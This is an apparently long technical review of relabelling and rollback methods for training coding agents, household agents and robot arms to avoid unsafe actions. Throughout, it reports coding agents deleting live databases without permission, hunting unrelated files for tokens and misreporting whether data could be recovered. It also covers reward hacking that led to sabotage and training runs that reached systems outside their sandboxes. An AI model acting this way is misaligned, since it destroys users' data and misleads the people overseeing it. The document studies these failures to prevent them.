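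The prompt must also describe the behaviour accurately. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt saying that the model's code often had a subtle error reduced the broader misbehaviour. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Small changes in wording could matter too. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". A hindsight relabeller writes a new instruction for every run, so probably only some of its instructions would protect the model.

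Safety training may also make the label less protective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested how well such prompts brought out bad advice and broader misbehaviour before fine-tuning, and found that they often failed, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which worked better. A careful coding agent might similarly refuse "Delete the production database" or ask for confirmation. The label would then protect that agent poorly, by the calculation above, although the agent was safer to begin with.

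### How inoculation differs from relabelling after the fact

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers already knew what was wrong with the data and wrote prompts to match. They used fixed collections of answers, none of which changed a live system. A hindsight relabeller has to find the damage by reading a run the agent produced, and if it doesn't recognise `db:push` as a deletion, it can't write a request for the deletion.

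In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning. It trained a model on coding tasks where the model could get a reward by cheating, and learning to cheat led to broader misbehaviour, including sabotage. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed much less of the broader misbehaviour. Here too the model saw the permission before it acted, whereas a relabelled agent acted under its original instruction.

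Wichers and colleagues outline an experiment that comes closer, but they didn't run it. It would apply hindsight relabelling to a known flaw. The model would answer an ordinary prompt, and training would then pair that answer with a prompt that requests the unwanted behaviour.

Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. People often ask coding agents for legitimate deletions, such as removing an old test database, so an agent trained on "Delete the production database" might see similar wording every day. The PocketOS agent had confused a live volume with a staging one, and more training to obey deletion requests wouldn't correct that mistake.

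*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to control which prompts trigger the behaviour. It gives the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that ask for the opposite behaviour. For a coding agent, developers would add successful repairs under instructions such as "Change nothing without permission" to the relabelled deletions. The model would then train on runs that obey the restriction as well as runs that delete data on request. Such repairs may be scarce, though, because developers turn to relabelling when they have few successes.

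A simpler objection to the label "Delete the production database" is that the run would be a poor example even if the user had requested the deletion. A careful agent would confirm which database the user meant, check for a recent backup and report accurately whether anyone could restore the data. The Replit agent did none of this before it ran the command, and it gave the wrong answer about recovery afterwards. A verifier that checks only whether the database is gone would still approve the run as a good example of how to carry out a dangerous request.

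### Keeping only the steps before the deletion

A developer could also cut the run off before the agent did damage. In the Replit-style example, the agent had read the code and queried the database before it ran `db:push`. The developer could label those steps a success at the task "Check whether the app's database returns any data". Li and colleagues' method already cuts runs short, though at the step where the agent achieves a goal.

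The instruction has to match what the agent established. The Replit agent reported that the database appeared empty, which could mean that it was empty or that the query was faulty. Relabelling the run with the instruction "Confirm that the database is empty" would count a possible mistake as a correct finding.

The run can also easily be cut too late. The PocketOS agent did its damage with one request, but by then it had decided to delete a volume and searched unrelated files for a token. An example that ended just before the request would still teach the agent to look for credentials that nobody had given it for the task, so the cut would have to come before the search. PAINT's binary search for the first irreversible state wouldn't find that point, because reading a token doesn't destroy anything.

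A shortened run contains no deletion, so training on it doesn't directly teach the agent to delete data or to avoid doing so. It can still lead to more deletions by making the agent better at reaching the point where it might delete something. For example, an agent that reaches that point in 50% of its tasks and deletes data in 10% of those cases will delete data in 5% of all tasks. If training on shortened runs helps it reach that point in 80% of tasks, it will delete data in 8% of all tasks, even though the 10% rate hasn't changed.

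The shortened run also doesn't show what the agent should do next. A person could add an ending in which the agent reports that the query returned no rows and asks permission before changing anything. This would probably make the example much more useful, but because the ending never happened, the developer should store it as a written demonstration, not as part of the agent's recorded behaviour.

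### Keeping the run as a failure

The remaining label keeps the original instruction, including the rule, and marks the run as a failure. Of the four labels, only this one directly trains the agent not to delete data in that situation, but the effect depends on the training method.

Basic supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its examples, so the developer would have to leave the run out. Direct preference optimisation can use the run as the rejected response if there is a better response to the same prompt. The version that ends with the agent asking permission would be a natural choice. Both responses can begin with the same investigation, so they differ only in what the agent does next.

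In group relative policy optimisation, the rewards don't train the model when every run in a group gets 0, so a run that deletes data needs a lower reward than the other failures. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail and one of them deletes the database. If that run gets −1 and the rest get 0, the average reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The run that deleted the database then gets a score of −2.65, and each of the others gets 0.38.

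The penalty therefore makes deletion less likely, but it also slightly reinforces seven runs that failed for other reasons. The penalty has no effect if all eight runs delete the database, because their rewards are again identical.

Penalizing the whole run would also discourage its good steps. After the agent in TechRadar's story deleted the live files, it told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. Developers want such reports. If training makes every part of a destructive run less likely, it may teach an agent to hide damage as well as avoid it.

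It would be better to label the steps separately:

| Step in a run like Replit's | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| Reading the code and querying the database | Keep, if the steps were useful |
| Running `db:push` without permission | Penalise |
| Reporting the deletion | Keep, or reward separately |
| Claiming without checking that a rollback is impossible | Penalise |

The reward for reporting the deletion should be smaller than the penalty for deleting the data, or an agent could gain by causing damage and then reporting it. Nobody seems to have tested this scheme on relabelled coding runs. It also needs a person or a reliable model to judge each step, which takes more work than giving the whole run one reward.

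Penalties for deleting data can also make an agent too reluctant to delete. In the developer's account above, about 7,300 of the deleted files were supposed to be deleted, and an agent that refused to delete anything would have failed the task. Training therefore also needs authorised deletions in which the agent checks the target first. Runs in which a user asked for the deletion would be better examples of this than accidental deletions relabelled with a new instruction.

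### Rewarding agents for preserving a user's work

Developers can also create situations in which an agent is likely to destroy something and reward it for not doing so. OpenAI describes this approach in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025), a coding model. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to take destructive actions when they came across a user's changes. During reinforcement learning, a second model therefore played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it didn't undo those edits.

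This differs from hindsight relabelling because the developer decides before the run starts what the agent must preserve. The training system has a record of the simulated user's edits, so it can check whether they are still there at the end. It doesn't have to infer from a log whether a deletion mattered or whether a backup exists. The instruction also stays the same, so a failed run can't be labelled a success for completing a task that nobody set.

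OpenAI also tested whether its models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions, and reported that this model scored better than GPT-5-Codex. The company designed both the training and the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave with an unfamiliar hosting service. Keeping a user's edits to a file is also a narrower skill than recognising that a token found in an unrelated file can delete a live database. A developer could extend the method by putting such a token in a simulated project and rewarding the agent for not using it.

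The same check could support relabelling. Before each run, the training system would record the state of the files, databases and accounts that the agent had no permission to change. If any of them were different afterwards, the system would not relabel the run as a success under any new instruction. This would have caught all three deletions described here, even where the log was misleading, because it doesn't rely on the agent's description of the run. It would miss anything the developer forgot to record, and it couldn't detect an agent reading or sending private data without changing it.

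Access controls protect data regardless of what an agent learned in training. After the Replit deletion, Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode. Railway now delays all deletions for 48 hours, however they are requested. But if developers train agents in a system with an undo function, they should still penalise unauthorised deletions that get undone. Otherwise the agent may learn that deletion is harmless and then work in a system that can't reverse it.

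The checks also need to cover systems outside the simulated project. In 2026, some training and test runs reached real systems outside their sandboxes, so resetting a sandbox may not undo everything an agent did.

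## Household agents: returning to the unsafe step

In a simulated kitchen, software can check every object after each action and restore the scene to an earlier state. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses both abilities to train a household agent on its own unsafe runs. It returns to the step where the agent went wrong, lets the agent choose again, and trains it to prefer the safer choice.

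The agent is Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input. It receives images of the room from several cameras and picks one action at a time, such as opening the fridge or wiping a plate.

### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

The main test uses simulated household tasks from *IS-Bench*, a benchmark by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025). Each task has a goal and usually some safety conditions. Some conditions must hold before a risky action (a plate must be clean before food goes on it) and others afterwards (the stove must be off after cooking).

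The untrained agent completed 21 of the 32 test tasks (65.6%), but only one safely (3.1% of the 32), so about 95% of its successes were unsafe. A relabeller or verifier that checked only completion would accept all 21 runs as good examples.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.8% of tasks and 42.5% safely. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o's safe completions rose to 67.5%, so its main difficulty was noticing the hazards. Newer models may do better.

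A more careful check of the final scene would still miss some violations. Suppose an agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. The scene ends with an apple on a clean plate, just as in a safe run, so Hindsight Experience Replay would give both runs the same goal, even though the apple has touched the dirt. IS-Bench catches the violation because it checks the plate before the apple goes on it. GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky action, but only 16.7% of those that had to hold before one. Precautions that must come before an action matter most when the action is irreversible, because taking them late may achieve nothing.

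### How SafeBranch builds a training pair

In one task, the agent has to take a peach from the fridge and put it on a soiled plate. It should wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. If the agent opens the fridge and then tries to put the peach on the dirty plate, the method works like this:

1. Before the simulator carries out the action, a rule checks the plate and finds that it is still dirty.
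2. A critic model, GPT-4o, looks at the scene and the earlier actions and writes a hint, such as "wipe the plate first".
3. The simulator returns to the state before the unsafe step, with the fridge open and the plate dirty.
4. The agent sees the same scene and history, plus the hint, and proposes wiping the plate.
5. The method removes the hint and stores both actions as a pair for the same situation, with wiping preferred and placing the peach rejected.

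The open fridge becomes a violation only if the agent finishes without closing it. Another rule checks for this at the end of the run, and the critic then selects the step to change. Here the agent only needs to close the fridge before declaring the task done. If the agent had left an object in a dangerous place, the critic would go back to the step where the agent put it there.

Lee and colleagues call such a decision a safety-critical step, because it determines whether the agent continues the task safely or unsafely. In the coding example, a developer could write a better ending to a run by hand, but nobody would know whether it worked. With rollback, the agent can return to the step and test the alternative.

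The researchers collected 608 runs, which triggered 853 safety checks, 268 before an action and 585 at the end of a run. A judge model and the researchers removed faulty repairs, which left 633 pairs, 475 of them from training tasks. The agent first learned to imitate the safe actions, then trained on the pairs with the direct preference optimisation loss.

Finding the right step is harder when the danger depends on something that happened earlier, as it did in 390 of the 743 pairs the judge examined. After rollback, the agent avoided the same hazard in 255 of those 390 pairs, or 65%.

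### Removing the hint is not changing the goal

Lee and colleagues use the term "hindsight relabeling" for removing the critic's hint. Unlike the relabelling in the earlier sections, this leaves the agent's task unchanged. The peach still has to go on the plate, and the unsafe action is still a bad one.

The two edits can have opposite effects. Hindsight instruction Replay deletes a constraint that the response broke, so the model may learn that breaking it is acceptable when the instruction omits it. SafeBranch teaches the agent to take a precaution without being told, because it deletes advice that the action followed.

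Removing the hints from the training prompts made a large difference. When the researchers left them in and then tested the agent without hints, safe completions fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. For an agent trained only by imitation, they fell from 21.9% to zero. In one case, an agent trained with hints justified its action by citing guidance that was no longer in its prompt.

### Why one step can teach more than a whole run

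As with the coding agents, a single label on the peach run would reinforce or discourage its good and bad steps together. Comparing a safe run with an unsafe one helps less than it might seem. The runs may differ in many ways that have nothing to do with safety, such as which cupboard the agent opened first. For a pair of actions at one step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

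where *h* is the situation, *y*⁺ the safe action and *y*⁻ the unsafe one. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy. For whole runs, the expression in square brackets becomes a sum over all steps, and the loss depends only on the total.

The model can therefore reduce the loss without learning the safety lesson. Suppose two ten-step runs differ in one choice about safety and nine irrelevant choices. If training shifts each irrelevant choice by 2 units in the preferred direction, the shifts add up to 18. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, the training signal falls from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(−1.8) ≈ 0.14, a drop of over 70%, before the agent has learned anything about the plate. In a one-step pair, the signal stays at 0.5 until the model changes its preference between the two outputs.

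### What the results support

The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed after each kind of training. The last two columns use altered versions of IS-Bench tasks, one with an extra object in the scene and one with an unfamiliar target object.

| Training | Completed | Completed safely | Safely, extra object | Safely, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
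| Imitation of safe runs | 59.4 | 21.9 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Preferences between whole runs | 65.6 | 0 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| The same, where both runs completed the task | 59.4 | 0 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| SafeBranch | 59.4 | 28.1 | 35.5 | 46.9 |

The comparison with whole-run preferences is the most convincing. SafeBranch completed nine of the 32 original tasks safely, while neither whole-run method completed any safely. Without the initial imitation stage, it still completed eight, so that stage can't explain the difference.

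The advantage over imitation is much less certain. SafeBranch leads by nine tasks to seven on the original set, by about one task out of 147 with an extra object, and by about five out of 138 with a new target. The imitation data also included the safe actions that the rollbacks had produced, so most of the improvement may come from finding a safe action at the right step, and less from contrasting it with the unsafe one. The contrast helped more with individual safety conditions. With an extra object in the scene, SafeBranch met 58.9% of them, compared with 39.0% for imitation.

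The 28.1% figure is also probably too high. The researchers trained the agent once, saved seven versions along the way, and chose the best on the same 32 tasks they used for the reported result. The second-best version completed only 16.1% safely. The altered sets are larger, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether those sets exclude variants of the training tasks.

The paper's headline claim of "roughly ten times more safe successes" applies to the set with new target objects, where safe completions rose from 4.8% to 46.9%. With an extra object, they rose about sevenfold, from 5.1% to 35.5%. Both multiples are large partly because the untrained agent finished safely only about 5% of the time.

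Improving safety lowered task completion from 21 to 19 of the original tasks, from 89.9% to 81.9% with an extra object, and from 80.3% to 69.4% with a new target. Ten of the 19 completions on the original tasks were still unsafe, and nine of those ten left a hazard at the end.

The agent also remained weak on some of the most serious hazards, which an average over all hazards would not show. Across the three test sets, it met 31 of 42 conditions about falling objects but only 8 of 36 about fire, 11 of 32 about electric shock and 1 of 13 about water damage.

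*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, which tests whether a model picks the right action when it meets a hazard in a kitchen. After training on this benchmark's data, the agent's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 43.8%. Accuracy rose from 3.4% to 42.8% for property damage but stayed at 7.9% for food spoilage, for which the method produced no training pairs. Lee and colleagues reported results for five of the benchmark's six hazard types, leaving out fire.

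This result provides little evidence about rollback, because the runs were recorded in advance. The researchers gave the agent a hint about the type of hazard and kept only the answers that matched the benchmark's correct action. They never restored a scene or let the agent carry out its choice.

### Keeping the critic at run time

SafeBranch uses the critic only during training. The researchers also tested an untrained agent that used the critic while it worked. That agent completed 40.6% of the original tasks safely, 52.4% with an extra object and 61.6% with a new target, beating SafeBranch on all three sets. However, the critic detected problems using the benchmark's own safety rules, which wouldn't be available in a real home.

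Building the SafeBranch data took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o. A critic that checks every step adds calls to every task, and would reach the same number after about 235 tasks. A developer might still reasonably accept the extra calls where one mistake could start a fire.

The run-time system also carried out unsafe actions when a repair failed. In five runs with an extra object, the critic correctly objected to an action, but the agent couldn't carry out the suggested repair because it hadn't wetted the cleaning rag. The software then took the original unsafe action. When an action is irreversible, the system should stop and ask for help instead.

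### Safety rules have to exist before training

SafeBranch can learn only from violations that its rules detect. If no rule covers a cat in the washing machine, for example, it won't detect a violation when the agent starts the machine. For IS-Bench, GPT-4o drafted safety principles and turned them into formal conditions, and people filtered the principles and checked a safe plan for each task. A typical condition is that the stove must be off.

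The rules also use facts that the simulator records, such as whether a plate is stained. A real kitchen has no such record, so a robot would have to judge this from camera images and would sometimes be wrong.

A model could look for hazards without fixed rules, but when Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested 11 models, nearly all reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none. A training pipeline that relied on these reports would discard many good runs. The models also often failed to act on hazards they could recognise. Given text descriptions of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards but chose the right response to only 60.1% of them.

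### What a snapshot can restore

The other requirement is a state that the developer can restore. For software agents, this usually means taking a snapshot of the sandbox. Copying the files is often not enough. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding-agent systems restore files with Git but leave running programs as they were. A program may then hold information in memory that no longer matches the files on disk.

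*SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, avoids this by forbidding background processes. Every command has to finish before the turn ends, so only what is on disk carries over to the next turn. The system can then save the disk after each turn and start a fresh virtual machine from any saved point. This makes rollback reliable inside the sandbox, but it excludes tasks that need a server to keep running between turns.

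*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, so it also saves the memory of running programs, including the browser. It compares what the agent sees before and after a restoration, but notes that a match doesn't prove the two states are identical. Outside services are a particular problem. For example, a snapshot of PocketOS's project folder would not have contained the database volume that the agent deleted at Railway. SafeBranch could return such an agent to the moment before the deletion request and record a better choice, but this would not restore the volume.

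Lee and colleagues suggest that, with a physical robot, a person or safety monitor could stop a dangerous action before it happens and pair it with a safe correction. After a recoverable mistake, they suggest, an operator could restore the scene by hand. They recommend simulation or early intervention for irreversible hazards, though they tested none of this on a real robot. Early intervention could replace only part of the method, since 585 of the 853 violations were found at the end of a run. A reversibility estimate, like those for goal-reaching agents, might help decide which actions to stop.

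### Can a simulator or world model stand in?

A simulator can reproduce accidents at little expense if its physics is close enough to reality. According to *PolaRiS* (2025), an earlier simulator called SIMPLER failed to predict the real-world performance of recent general-purpose robot policies. *PolaRiS* rebuilds real scenes in simulation and reports a much closer match between simulated and real task performance. However, a simulator could predict how often a robot picks up a glass without predicting when the glass will crack.

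A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action, often as video. It could let a robot try the alternative without anyone rebuilding the scene. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) argues for training robots this way because they can fail without damaging hardware. Its model produced realistic missed grasps and other failures, in one case after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations.

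World models can also be good at ranking robot policies. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model's scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with their real-world scores. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, although its simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones.

Rollback requires the model to predict what a particular action will do, including when it goes wrong, which is more demanding than producing a correct ranking. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on this and found large errors. Their main test compared each model with a conventional simulator, which they reran to measure ordinary random variation.

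The rates at which different policies failed at each stage of a task had a correlation of 0.903 between the reruns and the original results, compared with 0.095 for the best world model. In one block-sorting task, 66% of the simulator's runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the small block. A world model called DreamDojo predicted only 6% of failures at that step and 46% at a later placing step. A critic using DreamDojo's predictions could easily send the robot back to the wrong step.

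The world models also underestimated how much small changes in a scene affect a policy's success rate. Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model predicted too small a difference. When they turned a bottle a further 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

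These errors often make actions look better than they are. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the world model shows a clean lift, even though its prompt says the attempt failed. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model having seen mostly successes in training. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a system searching for good actions can end up choosing those whose results the model overestimates. In SafeBranch, such a model could approve a "safe" alternative that causes the same accident.

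Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this optimism and partly corrected it in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, ran the altered versions from the same starting point, and trained the world model on what happened. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failing actions that the model rated as likely successes fell from 79.6% to 30.2%. For a physical arm moving a cup, a similar measure fell from 90% to between 33% and 40%.

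The corrected model wrongly rejected 38% of successful actions in the simulated tasks, compared with 31% for the original model. If half of all proposed actions would succeed, about 46% of those the original model approved would succeed, which is worse than choosing at random. The correction raises this to 67%, so a third of the approved actions would still fail. On a set of longer tasks, the corrected model was no better than chance at telling success from failure.

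Xu and colleagues also found that the model learned more from failures that shared a starting point than from an equal number from the robot's separate attempts. This is consistent with the argument for comparing actions at one step. But somebody has to carry out the failing actions to collect the data, which is acceptable if the result is a dropped cup but not if it is a kitchen fire. For irreversible damage, developers would need a conventional simulator or expendable copies of the objects, and the world model would have to generalise from those.

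## Robot arms: relabelling failures from video

Without a simulator's record of the scene, a relabeller usually has to work out from video what a robot arm did. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method for this, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), and tests it on simulated arms and a real one.

The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. In the real-robot experiment, the instruction was "put the green container in the bowl", but the untrained arm often grasped a roll of tape instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives that run a reward of 0. LfH keeps the 0 and also trains on the run under a new instruction, such as "move the tape to the bowl".

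An earlier paper, *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022), used hindsight instructions for a simulated robot arm that touched the wrong object. Either a hard-coded rule or a small network wrote the new instruction, such as "reach the blue cube". The simulator counted a touch as a success only if it was light and didn't move either object far. LfH replaces the simulator's check with a vision-language model's judgement of a video, and sets no limit on how hard the arm touches an object or how far objects move.

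### How LfH relabels a group of runs

LfH builds on GRPO, so it works with groups of runs that had the same instruction, eight in simulation and four on the real arm. It goes through five steps:

1. If the group's average reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one of its failed runs at random.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, watches that run through one fixed camera. It also gets a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper touched nothing, the model answers "Nothing" and LfH doesn't relabel the group.
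3. Otherwise, the model writes one instruction of under 20 words that describes what the robot did.
4. The model then watches every run in the group and judges whether the robot completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
5. The policy trains on the original group and the relabelled group together.

The whole group has to share one instruction because GRPO scores each run against the group's average. If each of eight runs got its own accurate instruction, all eight would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group. If some runs failed their new instructions, the scores would partly reflect which instructions were easy. For example, a run that touched the tape might score higher than one that nearly put the container in the bowl.

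Now suppose all eight runs share the instruction "put the tape in the bowl". Two succeed, one is unclear and five fail, so the average reward is about 0.31. The successes score 1.60, the failures −0.73 and the unclear run 0.44. Training therefore reinforces the actions that put the tape in the bowl, and slightly reinforces the unclear run too, because its reward of 0.5 is above the group's average. An unclear run has a neutral effect only when about half the group succeeds.

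Sharing an instruction also reduces the bias towards lucky risks that affects Hindsight Experience Replay. Suppose an arm has to fetch a cup from a locked cupboard. In all eight runs it forces the lock, which opens 30% of the time and otherwise jams, and no run delivers the cup. LfH picks a run in which the lock opened and writes the instruction "open the cupboard". Labelling each run by its own outcome would make forcing look certain to work, as in the earlier lock example. LfH instead scores the jams as failures at "open the cupboard", so forcing appears to work in (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8 ≈ 39% of runs. The figure is above 30% only because the run that supplied the instruction always counts as a success.

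But this correction depends on which run LfH picks. If it picks one that jammed the lock, the instruction might become "jam the cupboard lock", and every run that jams the lock would get a reward of 1. Nobody has tested LfH on a task like this.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The main simulated tests used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that keeps familiar scenes but changes the object, target or action in the instruction. The researchers trained on four sets of ten tasks and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. GRPO stopped improving after about 30 training steps, and LfH reached the same level in 6, which is the basis for the claim of five times fewer runs. LfH could use 70–80% of its groups, while GRPO could use only 20–40% because the rest had nearly uniform rewards.

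LfH learned faster than a method that rewards partial progress, which is another way to get more out of failed runs. The researchers based that reward on Robometer, a model that estimates from video how far a robot has got with its task. LfH also improved two other VLA models, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT.

On the real arm, the policy first learned nine other tasks from 20 demonstrations each. It never succeeded in putting the green container in the bowl. After 160 training runs, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO. The published settings suggest 32 test runs for each method, so those percentages would fit 18 and 7 successes. The difference is large, but the researchers trained only once with each method, so part of it could be due to chance. A person judged whether the arm had completed the original task, so mistakes by the vision-language model can't have inflated that reward.

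Several further tests support the view that accurate labels matter:

| Change to LfH | Result |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the original instruction and keep the original rewards | Slightly better than GRPO |
| Keep the original instruction and let the model judge the rewards | Slightly better than GRPO |
| Give random rewards | Little gain |
| Remove the object list | Smaller gain, with less consistent labels |
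| Remove the "Nothing" option | Smaller gain, because idle runs become false examples |
| Remove the "unsure" option | Smaller gain, because unclear runs get a definite and possibly wrong reward |
| Use a much smaller vision-language model | Most of the gain remains |

The results also depend on how the policy trains on the labels. The researchers adapted an older method that imitates each relabelled run and so cannot use the failures in a group. By step 20, it succeeded on 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH.

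Even with the object list, the model sometimes describes things that probably didn't happen. One simulated arm was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model relabelled its attempt as "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". If that label earned a reward, the policy would learn to associate some other movement with pouring. That could be worse outside the simulator, where a spill can't be undone.

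### Correcting for the change of instruction

The arm chose its actions under the original instruction *g*, but LfH trains it under the hindsight instruction *g′*. An exact correction has to allow for two differences. The arm might have chosen a different action at this step, and it might never have reached this position at all. The weight for step *t* is therefore a product of importance ratios over that step and all earlier ones:

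$$W_t = \prod_{s=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_s \mid o_s, g')}{\pi(a_s \mid o_s, g)}$$

where $o_s$ is the camera image at step *s* and $a_s$ is the action. The trouble is that small differences compound. This table shows what happens if the ratio is the same at every step:

| Ratio at each step | Product after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 436 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.002 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
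| 1.06 | 1.8 | 339 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

In the LfH experiments, the median ratio for a single step was 0.94 and the median product of the ratios was 1.9 × 10⁻¹². If every ratio were 0.94, it would take 436 steps to reach that product, but real ratios vary from step to step. About one product in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, while the largest 10% carried 68.7% of the total weight, so a policy trained with these weights learns mostly from a small share of the samples. Both the exact correction and a version that rescaled the weights did worse than plain GRPO.

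LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

HiR makes a similar choice for each token of a text response. This choice introduces some bias. Suppose the arm moves towards the green container, hesitates, and then takes the tape. An arm told to take the tape would probably have gone straight there, so it would rarely reach the position where the first arm changed direction. The exact correction would give little weight to what the first arm did from that position, but LfH gives it nearly full weight. The bias is small if the two instructions lead to similar movements, and the results suggest that the benefits outweigh it. LfH also limits how much the relabelled group contributes to an update, so that a few bad labels can't dominate it.

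Neither correction takes safety into account. An importance ratio depends on how likely an action is, so an action that cracks the bowl can get the same weight as one that doesn't.

### Does the arm learn to do the wrong task?

Rewarding the arm for handling the tape could teach it to handle the tape whatever the instruction says. The best evidence on this comes from a simulated task, "close the microwave". The untrained policy never succeeded, and many of its runs involved a mug instead. LfH relabelled runs with instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and rewarded them.

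The arm's rate of reaching for the mug when told to close the microwave fell to 0% as success rose from 0% to 94%. If those rewards had leaked into the original task, the arm should have kept reaching for the mug. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups but left the runs, rewards and scores unchanged, success fell from 94% to 0%. The policy was therefore learning from the match between instructions and behaviour, and variation in the rewards alone didn't help it.

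This is good evidence against simple leakage, but it comes from one task, in which the unwanted behaviour competed with success. An arm handling the mug isn't closing the microwave, so once some runs succeed, the original reward penalises handling the mug. A side effect that doesn't prevent success gets no such penalty. If the arm slammed the microwave door hard enough to damage the hinge, the run would still receive a reward of 1 under the original instruction and possibly under several hindsight instructions. The same problem arises in the backup example from the discussion of text instructions, where deleting the backups doesn't stop the agent from deleting the temporary files.

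### How often models misjudge robot videos

The relabelled rewards are only as accurate as the model's judgements of success and failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. No model scored above 60% on assembly tasks that depended on close contact between parts.

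In the mistakes that Navasardyan and colleagues looked at, models usually called the attempt a success when the video was unclear. In one case, an apple fell on the way to a bowl and was missing from every later frame, but the model wrote that it was clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, a model counted the run as a success because the gripper seemed from one camera to be holding some grapes, although two other views showed them still on the table. LfH uses only one view, so its judge can't compare views.

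Newer models do better in some settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models on four frames from each attempt. Their balanced accuracy was 92% to 93% on recordings of SO-101 robots, but 74% to 79% on recordings from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. More frames might have helped, but Chen's own model, which saw ten frames, reached only 78% on the second set. A human viewer couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of 200 videos that people had shared online, so some of the difficulty lies in the recordings.

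To see what these figures could mean for relabelling, suppose that a quarter of a group's runs truly completed the hindsight instruction, and that the judge is equally good at recognising successes and failures:

| Judge and recordings | Balanced accuracy | Share of accepted runs that truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, SO-101 robot | 93.3% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the eight other settings | 77.8% | 54% |
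| Best model in *FailBench*, average | 77% | 53% |
| Best model in *FailBench*, contact-heavy assembly | 60% | 33% |

A judge biased towards success would do worse than this. But the "unsure" option removes some doubtful cases, and the good results with a smaller model suggest that LfH can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. As with AgentHER's mislabelled web tasks, this means rising task success doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

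The wording of an instruction can also change the judge's verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same robot video with different phrasings of the same task. Qwen3-VL-235B, from the same model family as LfH's judge, gave 20% to 26% of the videos (depending on the kind of rephrasing) both a failing and a passing score. LfH's judge may contradict itself less often, because it answers a simpler question than where a run falls on that test's five-point scale. But another model call writes LfH's instructions, with some randomness, so whether a run gets 1 or 0 could depend on chance wording.

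Jeung and colleagues found that models trained specifically to score robot videos were much more consistent. RoboReward-8B, for example, contradicted itself on only 3% to 11% of videos. The consistency test used videos from a benchmark built by RoboReward's developers, though, which may have favoured their models. In *FailBench*, the same model had a balanced accuracy of only 62%, and specialised judges generally did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from.

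### What happens when a policy trains on a flawed judge

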